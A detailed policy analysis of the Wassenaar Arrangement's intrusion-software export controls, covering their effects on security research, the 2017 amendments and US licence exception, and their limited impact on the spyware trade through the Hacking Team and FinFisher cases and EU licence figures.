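By September 2015, opponents of the intrusion-software entry could cite two cases of defensive work being held back. A sponsor had withdrawn from a hacking contest, and a student had cut exploits from a dissertation. Most of their other evidence was predictions. Nobody appears to have published a survey or count measuring the effect, although the EU applied the 2013 wording for years while the United States did not.

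### HP and the Tokyo contest

Pwn2Own is a contest in which researchers win prizes for breaking into phones, browsers and other products. In 2015 its long-standing sponsor was Hewlett-Packard (HP), whose Zero Day Initiative bought every flaw that contestants demonstrated and immediately gave the details to the product's maker. The contest therefore served defenders, even though entrants had to write working exploits.

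The mobile edition was due to take place in Tokyo that November. In early September the organiser, Dragos Ruiu, announced that HP had pulled out because of how Japan had implemented the controls. Ruiu (2015), in *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*, called this the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording.

HP attributed its withdrawal mainly to the time licensing would take. Jewel Timpe, a senior manager for threat research, told the security news site Threatpost that details of each flaw had to pass from the researcher to HP and then to the manufacturer during the contest, and that the company could see no quick and easy way to license those transfers. In a formal statement quoted in SC Media's *HP pulls sponsorship of hacking contest over Wassenaar Arrangement*, HP also blamed the "complexity of obtaining real-time import/export licenses". HP did not say that Japan had refused it a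 licence. Timpe described the withdrawal as a "business and legal risk decision".

This story is often told with a figure of more than $1 million in legal costs. *Pwn2Own loses HP as its sponsor amid new cyberweapon restrictions* (Goodin, 2015) attributed the figure to Ruiu, a fierce critic of the controls who had just lost a sponsor. Timpe would not confirm the figure.

The Wassenaar wording alone does not explain HP's withdrawal from the Tokyo contest. HP had sponsored Pwn2Own in Vancouver that spring and planned to return the next year, although Canada also belonged to the Arrangement. Ruiu and Timpe both found Canada's rules much clearer than Japan's. Ruiu also thought a smaller contest could go ahead in Tokyo if he gave the flaws to manufacturers' representatives in Japan instead of sending them to the United States first.

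The Zero Day Initiative came back to Tokyo in October 2016, before the Wassenaar members had amended the entry. Its announcement, which the forum user QuoVadis (2016) reposted in *Presenting Mobile Pwn2Own 2016*, said it was returning "after taking a year off to do some paperwork" and offered more than $500,000 in prizes. By then Trend Micro, a security company based in Tokyo, owned the Initiative, and eWeek (2016) noted that this was the first Pwn2Own without HP's sponsorship. Trend Micro may have found the Japanese rules easier to deal with or been willing to take more risk.

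Entrants from countries that applied the controls also competed. According to SecurityWeek, a team from MWR Labs, a British firm, tried to break into a Nexus phone in 2016. The firm returned in November 2017 and used 11 flaws to take data from a Samsung Galaxy S8, according to Zero Day Initiative's *The Results* (2017). MWR may have obtained licences or decided that it didn't need any. The contest could still run under the 2013 wording, but it lost its main sponsor for a year because of that wording, which probably also caused a good deal of legal work.

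### The Northumbria dissertation

Grant Willcox studied ethical hacking at Northumbria University in England. His dissertation tested EMET, a free Microsoft tool that made flaws in other programs harder to exploit. He wrote three exploits, one of which got past all of EMET's protections. When he published the dissertation in mid-2015, he left out the pages describing the exploits.

The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015) reported two obstacles that kept a student, Willcox, from releasing his exploits. The university's ethics board ruled out public release because it "would be too risky for the University" if someone used the exploits to attack a company. Willcox also considered giving them only to trusted researchers and companies, but he believed he would need an export licence to send them outside Britain.

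The pages are missing from the public version because of the ethics board's decision. As Threatpost pointed out, open publication would not have broken the export rules, but Willcox feared he would lose his degree if he defied the board. Because of the export rules, he didn't send the exploits privately to EMET experts abroad, who he thought would have given him useful feedback. He still planned to offer the exploits to security consultancies in Britain. The two causes may also be linked, because Willcox had researched the Wassenaar rules and submitted his findings to the board. About a month later, iTnews mentioned only the fear of violating Wassenaar.

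Willcox was probably too cautious about the exploits themselves, because British officials had told Privacy International that they did not require licences for zero-day exploits. However, the entry on know-how may well have covered his explanation of how the exploits worked. He could not easily have found this out. When he asked the British customs authority, it referred him to another government department without clarifying his position, and the government did not publish its guidance on intrusion software until August, after the dissertation had come out.

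Without the export rules, the public would probably have seen the same redacted dissertation, but a few foreign specialists might have seen the full one.

### Google's licence estimate

In comments on the US draft rule in July 2015, Google (2015) predicted that it would have to request "thousands - maybe even tens of thousands" of export licences. Because it had offices in many countries, it thought the rule could cover its staff's emails, bug-tracking systems, instant messages and even some face-to-face conversations about flaws. It also worked with outside researchers around the world, and eWeek reported that it had paid them more than $4 million the previous year for finding security problems in its products.

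The estimate depended on a disputed reading of the draft. The Commerce Department's FAQ stated that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not be controlled, but Google did not think it could rely on that. The number is so high that Google also seems to have assumed it would need a separate licence for nearly every exchange, whereas officials expected to issue broad licences. Google was lobbying against the rule and had an incentive to read it as widely as possible, though a cautious legal department might have read it the same way. Google never had to test its estimate because the draft did not take effect.

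Many other comments on the draft described what might happen. Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* recounts "hypothetical scenarios" in which researchers could not promptly warn a foreign software company about a flaw. Such scenarios are useful for testing a rule's wording, but they do not show how often the problem would arise. EFF had tried to collect actual experiences by also inviting comments from people whose work the European rules had hindered. Four years later, Ruohonen and Kimppa still wrote that academic research "may be affected".

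European licence statistics are the closest thing to a check on Google's number. Bromley and Maletta (2025), in *Export Controls and Spyware*, report 7 to 25 intrusion-software licences a year across the EU from 2015 to 2022. Even 1,000 licences for Google would have been 40 times the EU's highest annual count.

The gap suggests that European governments did not apply the entry to everyday conversations about flaws. It is weaker evidence of whether the entry deterred anyone. The figures do not show which products the licences covered, so some or all of them may have been for spyware. Only 14 member states supplied data on surveillance exports for 2022. Some companies may not have known they needed a licence. A researcher who decides not to share something never applies for one, so a severe chilling effect could produce the same low count as a harmless rule.

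### Did European research suffer?

The 2013 entry took effect in the EU at the start of 2015. American researchers faced no equivalent control at home until the United States adopted the amended version in 2021. If the original wording had badly damaged security research, European researchers should have fallen behind American ones, or at least complained loudly.

European researchers complained about the controls, but there is little sign that defensive research declined overall. Korzak writes that the EU adopted the controls fairly quickly, and that debate then moved to whether member states were applying them consistently. In Germany, the researcher behind the blog RCE Security feared in a post that the rules could end international bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report flaws. These programmes usually pay only if the company hears about the flaw before the public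 does, so a researcher could not avoid the licence requirement by publishing first. However, the researcher did not describe delaying or abandoning any report.

The British guidance said there was no intention to inhibit security research. Officials aimed to decide most licence applications within 20 days and 99% within 60. Tom Cross, a security executive, thought this was much too slow when new zero-day flaws were appearing every week.

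European researchers were evidently still selling their findings to US companies in 2021, six years after the entry took effect. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) reproduces figures from an anonymous platform through which US companies paid researchers that year. Those in the EU received about $6.6 million and those in the United States about $6.7 million, or 15% of the total each. However, the Wassenaar members had exempted vulnerability disclosure in 2017, so these payments are weak evidence about the years when the original wording applied. They also can't show how much Europeans would have earned without the entry.

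The comparison has other weaknesses. Britain interpreted the entry more narrowly than the US draft did, so its experience does not show what the American version would have done. Germany already had a criminal law, the "Hacker Paragraph", that could discourage the same work. According to Just Security's *Empowering Security Researchers Will Improve Global Cybersecurity*, that law can apply to people who develop or distribute penetration-testing tools, so a cautious German researcher may have been worried about it rather than export controls. Export controls also affected some Americans, since HP, an American company, withdrew because of Japan's rules when the United States had none of its own.

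### What counts of reported flaws can show

Software companies often credit the people who report flaws to them. Scott and colleagues used these credits to look directly for a chilling effect from a Chinese regulation that took effect in September 2021. The regulation requires makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, and critics feared that researchers would stop reporting flaws to foreign companies. The study compared credits before and after three dates: the first draft law in July 2020, the regulation's publication a year later and the day it took effect.

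At Microsoft, credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July. They then averaged about 11 a month, whereas a statistical model based on earlier credits and on reports from elsewhere predicted about 27. Data from Apple and VMware showed no significant change at any of the three dates.

Scott and colleagues concluded that a US export restriction was a more likely cause of the drop at Microsoft than the draft law, although the timing had seemed to point to the law. Almost the whole drop came from Qihoo 360, a Chinese security firm whose credits fell from 691 before July 2020 to 11 afterwards. On 5 June that year, the US Commerce Department had put Qihoo on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations.

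The American restriction was an export control, so the case suggests that export law can disrupt the reporting of flaws. But it was aimed at a named company, and a list entry such as the one on intrusion software might have quite different effects. The amount of research also may not have fallen. Reports at Microsoft without a known country rose by a similar amount for some months. Microsoft may still have been fixing flaws reported by Qihoo without naming their source, in which case counting credits could understate the amount of research.

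### How a rule deters without enforcement

HP and Willcox both held back before any official had accused them of anything. Uncertainty about what a rule covers can deter people from sharing a flaw, because most of the benefit goes to the product's users. If a manufacturer offers $2,000 for a flaw and a lawyer charges $3,000 to work out whether reporting it requires a licence, the researcher would lose money even if no licence is needed.

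The possible penalties discourage researchers from guessing what the rules allow. Under the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, an individual who wilfully breaks the rules can face up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Prosecutors would be unlikely to pursue a student for an honest mistake, but the student has to rely on the prosecutors' judgement. Willcox wrote that he was keeping the exploits private to avoid "accidentally breaking any UK laws".

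Large companies can spread the cost of legal advice over many disclosures. In comments quoted in Business Insider's *Google is furious about proposed changes to US rules on cyberweaponry*, Google acknowledged that it had "a team of lawyers" to help, whereas Willcox had to interpret the control list himself. Organisations with lawyers can also make people without them more cautious. The organisers of Pwn2Own emailed entrants before the Vancouver contest to suggest taking legal advice, and this warning helped draw Willcox's attention to the rules. Legal advice does not always help, though, since HP consulted its lawyers and still withdrew.

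Rules on deemed exports, such as a professor's discussions of unpublished exploits with foreign graduate students, could have deterred people in a way that is even harder to observe. The professor could most easily have avoided the problem by leaving those students off the project, which no licensing office or software company would have recorded. The EU has no general rule on deemed exports, so its experience cannot show how much the American proposal would have harmed mixed-nationality teams.

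A rule may also change how people disclose flaws without stopping disclosure altogether. RCE Security noted that the exemption for public material favoured publishing everything at once, before the manufacturer had fixed the flaw. Someone who finds a way to turn a company's AI agent against the company's network has good reason to tell the developer privately. A rule that exempted public material and restricted private exchanges would give that person the same incentive to publish instead.

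### How strong the case is

HP's withdrawal is good evidence that the entry disrupted some defensive work, because the company gave up an event it had long supported and named export licensing as the reason. The Northumbria case is weaker evidence, but it shows that the rules discouraged a researcher from sharing work privately with people abroad. Both cases involved unpublished material that had to cross a border, and HP also had to move its material quickly. The evidence for a general decline in security research is weak. European researchers kept entering contests and collecting bounties, and the predictions of much wider harm mostly concerned an American rule that never took effect.

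A better test would use the credits that software companies gave people for reporting flaws from about 2012 to 2018. If the intrusion-software entry deterred researchers, Europeans should have reported fewer flaws to companies outside the EU after January 2015, but about as many to companies in their own countries. Their reports to companies outside the EU should then have recovered after the 2017 amendment. Comparing them with American researchers' reports would help separate the entry's effect from changes in the industry. Scott and colleagues warned that a study of legal protections for researchers in the EU might struggle with small samples because each country has its own laws. That problem would be smaller here because the entry took effect across the EU at the same time, although national licensing offices interpreted it differently.

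Credits would still miss work that nobody reported, so someone would also have to ask researchers whether they had dropped, delayed or rerouted a disclosure and why. A survey now would probably be too late to get reliable answers about 2015, but governments considering a rule on AI agents could run one before the rule takes effect and repeat it a year later. Licensing offices could also publish what each application was for and how long it took.

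## How the rules were amended in 2017 and 2021

In March 2016 the US commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, wrote that the United States would try to remove the intrusion-software controls from the Wassenaar list, as Hinck recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (2018). The other members did not agree. They kept the definition but narrowed the entries, and the United States adopted the narrower text in October 2021 with a licence exception of its own. This exception exempts more ordinary security work than the Wassenaar amendments do, but exporters have to answer several questions to find out whether they can use it.

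### Three changes to the Wassenaar text

In the entries on delivery platforms, the members replaced "operation" and "communication" with the narrower phrase "command and control". Security companies had complained that the old wording covered defensive tools as well as malicious ones. For example, an analyst studying captured spyware might write a program that exchanges messages with it to find out what it does. That program communicates with intrusion software, though the analyst isn't using it to spy on anyone.

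The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed this change at their 2016 plenary, although accounts of the reform usually date it to December 2017. The Arrangement's record of the plenary lists new wording for both platform entries. At the time, this looked like a minor concession. Federal Times' *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools* (2016) reported that the wider American request had failed, and SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* mentioned only "minor wording changes".

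The words "generation" and "delivery" stayed in the rules, so exploit generators and commercial testing suites that launch exploits remained on the list. In July 2017, a British official still gave penetration-testing software as an example of a controlled item, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's slides *Major changes made to the WA-LISTS 2012-2016* (2017).

The other two changes came in December 2017. One was a note exempting "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the technology entries. It answered the complaint that controlling know-how for developing intrusion software could cripple legitimate research. The Federal Register (2021), which printed the later US rule, gives the definitions:

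- Vulnerability disclosure means identifying or reporting a vulnerability to those responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it.
- Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about a security incident with those responsible for remedying it or coordinating the remedy.

Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why. Under this note, Grant Willcox could have sent Microsoft the dissertation pages on bypassing its EMET tool. The note would not clearly have covered sending them to the outside EMET specialists whose feedback he wanted, because they were not responsible for fixing the tool. The British slides had listed "bug bounty reports" as uncontrolled five months before the members agreed to the note, but researchers could now rely on the text of the rules.

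The note exempts know-how but not software, which leaves a gap. Defenders who take down a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, may need to send one another the software that controls it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who took part in the negotiations as a technical expert, described this problem in The Hill's *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*. She feared that licensing could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks, and she welcomed the new text as a solution. Virus Bulletin's *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017) also welcomed it. But a program for controlling a botnet can itself be a delivery platform, and the note does not apply to the platform entries. On the Wassenaar text alone, a defender would not need a licence to explain how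 the program works but might need one to send a copy.

The last change addressed the doubt over automatic updaters by adding a note to the software entry, 4D004. The members exempted software specially designed for updates and limited to providing them, on two conditions. The update must operate only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator, and it must not turn the updated program into intrusion software or a delivery platform.

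The first condition introduced the owner's consent, which Bratus had found missing from the definition. A company that patches another maker's old control system should now qualify if the power utility agrees. But the members added consent only to this note, not to the definition of intrusion software, so a penetration test that the owner orders can still involve controlled software. Updates to a controlled testing suite do not qualify, because the updated product is still a platform.

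### The US rule as a series of questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its rule on 21 October 2021. It adopted the amended Wassenaar entries and created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which also covers the second of the 2013 controls, on systems that monitor internet traffic. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, and the Bureau revised the exception that May. The text in force, eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, is easier to use as a sequence of questions:

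1. Is the item on the list? Delivery platforms are, along with know-how for developing intrusion software. Exploits are not, and neither is know-how that the exporter shares for vulnerability disclosure or incident response. Products with certain working encryption functions belong under separate encryption entries, which have their own exceptions.
2. Has someone published it? If so, the export regulations do not apply.
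3. Is it going to an embargoed country? If so, ACE is not available.
4. Is the recipient a government body, or someone acting for one, from a country in any of the five "D" groups? If so, ACE is not available, apart from some narrow exceptions.
5. Is the recipient a private organisation in a country in group D:1 or D:5? If so, ACE is available only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or for favoured recipients. These are subsidiaries of US companies, financial firms, insurers and civilian medical institutions.
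6. Does the exporter know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission? If so, ACE is not available.

An exporter who passes all six questions does not have to file anything. Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns, D:2 through D:4 concern nuclear weapons, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) put the number of countries facing these limits at nearly 40, including China.

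The table shows the result for a listed, unpublished intrusion-software platform if the exporter has no reason to expect misuse. France is in none of the D groups. Israel is in D:2 to D:4, so the limit on private recipients does not apply there.

| Recipient | France | Israel | China | Embargoed country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | No licence | Licence, with narrow exceptions | Licence | Licence |
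| Bank, insurer, hospital or US subsidiary | No licence | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Private company fixing a flaw or handling an attack | No licence | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Any other private company | No licence | No licence | Licence | Licence |

These questions arise only if there is an export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's FAQs, a tester who runs software on a server in the United States against a foreign client's network is not exporting it, but downloading the software onto the client's network first could be an export. Hosted access to an AI model resembles the first arrangement, since text crosses the border while the weights stay on the server.

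### Three exports

Suppose a US company sells a French bank a penetration-testing suite that launches exploits and directs the malware they install. The suite is on the control list and has not been published. France is not in a restricted group, and the bank wants to test its own network, so the company can use ACE instead of getting a licence. The FAQs give the same answer. The company could also sell the suite to a bank in China, because banks are favoured recipients. Under the 2015 draft, it would have needed a licence even for the French sale.

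In practice, ACE might not apply to the suite. Many commercial testing tools encrypt data or crack passwords, and the Bureau keeps those tools under its older encryption entries as long as these functions are usable. The company would then need a different licence exception, ENC. The law firm Akin Gump compares the two exceptions in *New Controls on Cybersecurity Items* and notes that ENC can involve classifying the product first and reporting some exports.

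If the company sells the same suite to a police agency in China, it needs a licence, because the buyer is a government body in a D country. The FAQs confirm this for defence, intelligence and state security agencies, whether or not the suite contains encryption. The Bureau requires a licence to send these governments a platform even for a defensive purpose such as incident response.

The narrow exceptions apply to places that belong to both a D group and a group of closer partners, which in 2021 were Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan. Their national incident response teams can receive platforms for dealing with attacks and fixing flaws. Their police and courts can receive only "digital artifacts", meaning traces found on a computer system, and only when investigating an attack on a favoured recipient. A drafting mistake by the Bureau originally let those police forces receive any of the controlled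 cybersecurity items. The Bureau corrected it in the final rule (Federal Register, 2022).

In the third case, an American researcher finds a flaw in a Chinese company's router and sends the company a description, a working exploit and an explanation of how the exploit gets past the router's protections. The description and the exploit are not on the list. The explanation would normally come under entry 4E001.c, but the company is responsible for fixing the router and the researcher wants it fixed, so the exemption for vulnerability disclosure applies. The researcher needs neither a licence nor ACE. The FAQs confirm this for a private report to any foreign vendor, even if nobody plans to publish the details.

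The answer would be the same for a state-owned company. The ACE regulation also applies its limits on governments to vulnerability disclosure. One FAQ answer says such exports need a licence, but a note says disclosure is exempt from the technology entries. The 2021 notice resolves this apparent conflict by stating that the exemption applies to every type of recipient. A state-owned Chinese telecoms operator could therefore receive the explanation without a licence, but not a platform for delivering the exploit.

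Under China's 2021 reporting rule, the company must report the flaw to a ministry, so the researcher may in effect be informing the Chinese government. The exemption has no condition about this. The question about known misuse is part of ACE, which the researcher does not need. The exemption only takes the explanation off the control list, so other export rules still apply. The researcher might need a licence if the company were on the Entity List, as Qihoo 360 was from 2020.

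### What the reforms fixed

Most of the routine work that the 2015 draft would have obstructed no longer needs a licence. A US company can send a testing suite to its own subsidiary anywhere except an embargoed country. It can share an unpublished exploit generator with a French university, although the generator is still on the control list. An American researcher can explain an exploit to the German company whose controller it attacks.

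ACE also covers most deemed exports. A professor in the United States can discuss unpublished exploitation methods with a Chinese graduate student if the student is not acting for the Chinese government. The professor would need a licence to include an Iranian student, because ACE excludes nationals of embargoed countries.

The Bureau expected the rule to produce about 170 licence applications a year, including only 50 under the new entries on intrusion software. Google had predicted that it alone would have to file thousands or even tens of thousands under the 2015 draft. The two figures are hard to compare because the Bureau had no export data for the new entries. It started from all US exports of telecommunications, computer and information services, estimated the number of shipments, and assumed that 0.03% of them would need a licence under the new entries. Even if the Bureau was wrong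 by a factor of ten, the burden would be far smaller than Google had feared.

Much of this improvement applies only in the United States. The Wassenaar members agreed to the exemptions for disclosure and updates, but not to ACE. In a country with no equivalent to ACE, a company may still need a licence to sell the same testing suite to a French bank.

### What stayed complicated, and for whom

A company that sells testing tools only to private customers in western Europe will rarely have trouble with the ACE exception. ACE is much harder to use for anyone who deals with governments, or with individuals in the D countries when it may be unclear who employs them. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* called ACE "a complex set of rules" for authorising most exports to most users.

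The Bureau received only 12 comments on the 2021 rule, compared with almost 300 on the 2015 draft. Several complained that the definition of a government recipient was vague, so the Bureau listed who is included. The list covers utilities, transport companies and certain arms dealers if a government owns 25% or more of their voting shares or can appoint most of their directors. The new definition is clearer, but an exporter may have to research a foreign railway's shareholders before sending it a security tool. The Bureau also specified that favoured recipients do not count as governments, so a state-owned bank is treated like any other bank.

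One company objected that the rule on people acting for a government would make exporters check researchers' and bug bounty hunters' affiliations before communicating with them, which would discourage collaboration across borders. The Bureau accepted that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the rule so that governments in the D countries could not obtain controlled items through intermediaries. AI companies' vetted-access schemes also require someone to find out who a user works for.

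In one example from the FAQs, an American incident responder agrees to train the security staff of a corporate partner in a D:1 country. ACE covers the training. The partner then mentions that a few local officials will attend, perhaps with technical consultants who work for the government. The responder now needs a licence, although the material and purpose are the same.

The exemptions also leave out much of the informal sharing that security research depends on. Commenters noted that researchers exchange information about attacks without having a particular flaw to fix. The Bureau replied that most of what they described, such as accounts of attackers' tactics, was never on the list, and it addressed this in its FAQs instead of changing the definitions. This helps with general warnings, but two researchers who compare unpublished methods for defeating memory randomisation are still sharing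 controlled know-how. They can rely on ACE if one is in the United States and the other is in France, but they need a licence if one works at a private Chinese security company and is not responsible for fixing anything.

The official estimate of the rule's cost left out the work of sorting out such cases. The Bureau counted 170 applications at 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, for a nationwide total of $2,520 a year. It counted nothing for exporters who use ACE, because they have no form to submit. One commenter called the total a gross underestimate, and the Bureau answered that nobody had supplied data or another figure. The commenter was almost certainly right, because most of the expense of an exception like this comes from working out whether it applies, and a few hours of a specialist lawyer's time could cost more than $2,520. Large exporters already employ people to do this, but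 an independent researcher with contacts in several D countries probably does not.

The Bureau revised the rules again in 2022 to close a loophole. Exporters could not use ACE if they had reason to expect misuse, but the encryption exception had no such restriction. A seller could have added encryption to a controlled tool and exported it under the encryption exception instead. The Bureau added the same restriction to that exception. Makers of AI scaffolding could exploit a similar gap in a rule on agents.

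### Eight years from agreement to rule

The Wassenaar members agreed on the original entries in December 2013, and the United States published its rule seven years and ten months later. The Commerce Department took 17 months to produce its first draft, and another 31 months passed before the members finished amending the text. Most of the American request failed in December 2016, and the US delegation had to wait a year for the next plenary.

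The longest delay came after the members had agreed the amendments, when the United States took 46 months to implement the intrusion-software entries. Wassenaar's procedures cannot explain this delay, because the United States implemented other changes from the same December 2017 plenary in October 2018, ten months later, according to International Trade Compliance Update. Dechert expected in *Export Controls* (2017) that the EU would adopt that year's changes at about the same time. Moussouris wrote after the plenary that the US government still had to decide whether to seek further changes or draft a new rule, and it eventually had to design ACE as well.

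There were drawbacks both to adopting the faulty text quickly and to waiting. According to Moussouris, every member that had agreed to the 2013 entries except the United States had adopted them by the end of 2017. Researchers in the EU therefore worked under the original wording for about four years. American researchers avoided it, but until March 2022 American companies also needed no licence under these entries to export delivery platforms. Encryption and wiretapping controls did cover some of their products.

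The Bureau corrected its own exception much faster. It published ACE in October 2021, and by May 2022 it had closed the police loophole, rewritten the definition of a government recipient and reorganised the text. A government that expects to get some details of a rule on AI agents wrong would do better to put those details in national exceptions, which it can revise in months, than in a definition that some 40 other countries must agree to change.

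## What the controls did to the spyware trade

The Wassenaar members added spyware platforms to their control list to keep the software from governments that spy on dissidents. The controls rarely prevented sales to those governments. European officials licensed exports to governments with records of abuse, and some vendors set up in countries with looser export rules. The controls did let prosecutors charge sellers who exported without a licence, and they left a partial record of the trade.

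### Hacking Team's licence

Italy restricted Hacking Team before the EU had any listed control on intrusion software. In March 2014 Privacy International sent the Italian authorities evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the Milan company's spyware. It asked them to impose a "catch-all", an order requiring licences for products not on a control list. Privacy International's *Hacking Team's Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* recounts that the economic ministry agreed because of human rights concerns. Hacking Team then had to seek approval for every export, and it warned officials that this could destroy the company.

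The EU's control on intrusion software took effect in January 2015. On 3 April the Italian ministry gave Hacking Team a global authorisation, which let it sell to 46 countries without applying again. Help Net Security's *Hacking Team's global export license revoked* lists them, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain, Egypt, Ethiopia and Saudi Arabia. Ethiopia's inclusion is hard to explain, because Human Rights Watch had shown in 2014 that the Ethiopian government was using Hacking Team's spyware against journalists and opposition members abroad, as its *Looking the Other Way* (2026) recalls. The company still had to report its destinations, but Italian officials supervised individual sales less closely than before the software was controlled.

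That summer hackers published Hacking Team's internal files, including its customer list, but the licence stayed in force until the ministry revoked it in spring 2016, two years before it was due to expire. A ministry committee said only that the authorisation was no longer in the public interest. The Financial Times, quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*, reported that the ministry had cited "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets. The decision came soon after Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, was tortured and murdered in Egypt. The ministry named no country, but many observers suspected a connection.

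After losing its global licence, Hacking Team could still sell within the EU and apply for individual licences to sell elsewhere. Its spokesman, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Italy's Hacking Team loses license to sell abroad*, said it expected to get them. Memento Labs took the company over in 2019, which IrpiMedia presents as a result of the scandal over the leaked files. Losing the global licence may have contributed, but the company would have had trouble finding buyers anyway after its customer list leaked.

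Hacking Team cancelled its contract with Sudan for a different reason. United Nations investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur had started asking about the contract.

### The FinFisher investigation

In 2015 the Munich-based FinFisher agreed to supply Turkey's intelligence service with monitoring software, training and support for more than €5 million, according to Munich prosecutors cited in DW's *Germany charges executives for selling spyware to Turkey* (2023). In 2017 its FinSpy spyware appeared on a fake version of a Turkish opposition campaign website, disguised as an app for protesters. Four German organisations and media outlets filed a criminal complaint, alleging that FinFisher had exported the software without a licence.

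According to ECCHR, a human rights group that joined the complaint, prosecutors opened an investigation in July 2019 and authorised searches of offices in Germany and Romania in October 2020. They also seized the companies' accounts. FinFisher stopped trading and filed for insolvency in early 2022. In May 2023 the prosecutors charged four former managers with intentionally breaking the licensing rules for dual-use goods. No verdict seems to have followed.

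Under the export rules, the alleged offence was selling without a licence, so German prosecutors did not have to prove that the managers were responsible for what Turkish agents did with the software. Seizing the accounts also put the company out of business before any court had ruled on the charges. But the licence requirement did not reveal the sale. The case began because the spyware turned up on a public website two years after the deal, and the charges came six years after that.

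### Why vendors could find a lenient regulator

A vendor that has trouble getting licences in one country can try selling from another, which Korzak notes some observers call "jurisdictional arbitrage". The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024 and found that vendors systematically set up foreign subsidiaries to get around restrictions. Its *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) gives the example of QuaDream, an Israeli vendor that opened a subsidiary abroad to reach European customers after export controls restricted it.

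Moving within the EU can also help a spyware firm avoid the controls. The EU's control list applies in every member state, but each state makes its own licensing decisions. Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023) reports that members of the European Parliament complained in May 2023 that Cyprus, Greece and Bulgaria were routinely flouting the restrictions on spyware.

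Human Rights Watch obtained Bulgarian records showing 2022 exports of intrusion software, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. Researchers had already documented Azerbaijani authorities using such tools against journalists and activists. Circles, a surveillance company affiliated with the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group, has a base in Bulgaria and Bulgarian export licences that run until 2028. The records do not name the exporter to Azerbaijan, and Human Rights Watch found no evidence in them that it was Circles. The Bulgarian ministry said it had "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the exports, citing commercial secrecy.

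The Wassenaar Arrangement cannot correct such differences, because each member decides on its own licences. One government can also keep a new kind of spyware off the list, because additions require consensus. In 2024 the European Commission proposed adding items to the EU list when delays in Wassenaar and similar bodies had left them uncontrolled. That would help control European vendors' exports, but also give those vendors another reason to leave the EU. Neither the EU nor the Arrangement controls licences in Israel, a non-member that is home to several of the best-known vendors.

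Some governments that license spyware exports also buy spyware. In 2021 journalists reported that several EU states had apparently used Pegasus, NSO's spyware. A European Parliament committee concluded in 2023 that some of them had broken EU law, as Korzak recounts. A country's export controls don't apply to what its government buys from abroad, and a government that relies on commercial spyware has less reason to want spyware makers put out of business.

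### What the EU licence figures show

The EU publishes figures for cyber-surveillance items, a category that includes phone interception systems as well as intrusion software. The table uses totals from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences granted | 330 | 293 |
| Applications refused | 20 | 13 |
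| Refusals as a share of decisions | About 6% | About 4% |

Intrusion software accounted for only 18 of the 320 applications in 2024, while interception systems accounted for 233. The applications named 71 destinations.

A refusal rate this low suggests that the controls blocked few sales, but it does not prove that officials were lax. Companies may not bother to apply if they expect a refusal, and officials may informally warn them not to apply. Outsiders cannot judge the decisions without knowing which products went to which governments. In its January 2024 guidelines, the Commission tells member states to report products and destinations separately, so readers cannot match them. The Commission told Human Rights Watch that fuller figures might identify the exporting companies because there were so few.

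Human Rights Watch therefore asked all 27 member states for their records. Seven supplied them, while France, Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among Europe's largest exporters of these items, did not. Sweden's licensing office sent its complete response, but the office had withheld much of its data from the Commission as well.

Because Poland's records happened to list only one type of product and no refusals, they showed that Poland had licensed phone interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The Rwandan authorities had been using Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. The Polish ministry replied that it had checked for possible human rights violations and "no such risk was identified". Either the officials did not know about Rwanda's record or they did not think it relevant to this sale, and both explanations suggest that the check was poor.

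### Controls on uses and on companies

Because control lists fall behind the market, the EU added an end-use control when it rewrote its export rules in 2021. Article 5 of the new regulation requires a licence for unlisted cyber-surveillance items that "are or may be intended" for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. In effect, it gives every member state the kind of power Italy used against Hacking Team in 2014.

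The article depends heavily on exporters. A company whose own checks show that a customer may misuse a product must notify the authorities, and could lose the sale as a result. The Commission's 2024 guidelines encourage companies to look for warning signs but do not require it. SIPRI had expected the guidelines to focus on explaining companies' duties, without trying to align how member states apply the rule.

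Article 5 also covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, a test that causes problems here as it did in the Wassenaar text. The Swedish company MSAB sells tools that bypass a phone's passcode and copy its contents. Police can use such tools openly on a phone they have seized from an activist. Sweden's licensing office told Human Rights Watch that the tools may fall outside the definition because their makers did not design them for covert use.

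There is little sign that Article 5 has changed much. In 2024, at least 297 of the 320 reported applications were for product types already on the control list, so Article 5 can have produced at most 23. Some exporters may have dropped a sale instead of applying, which the figures would not show.

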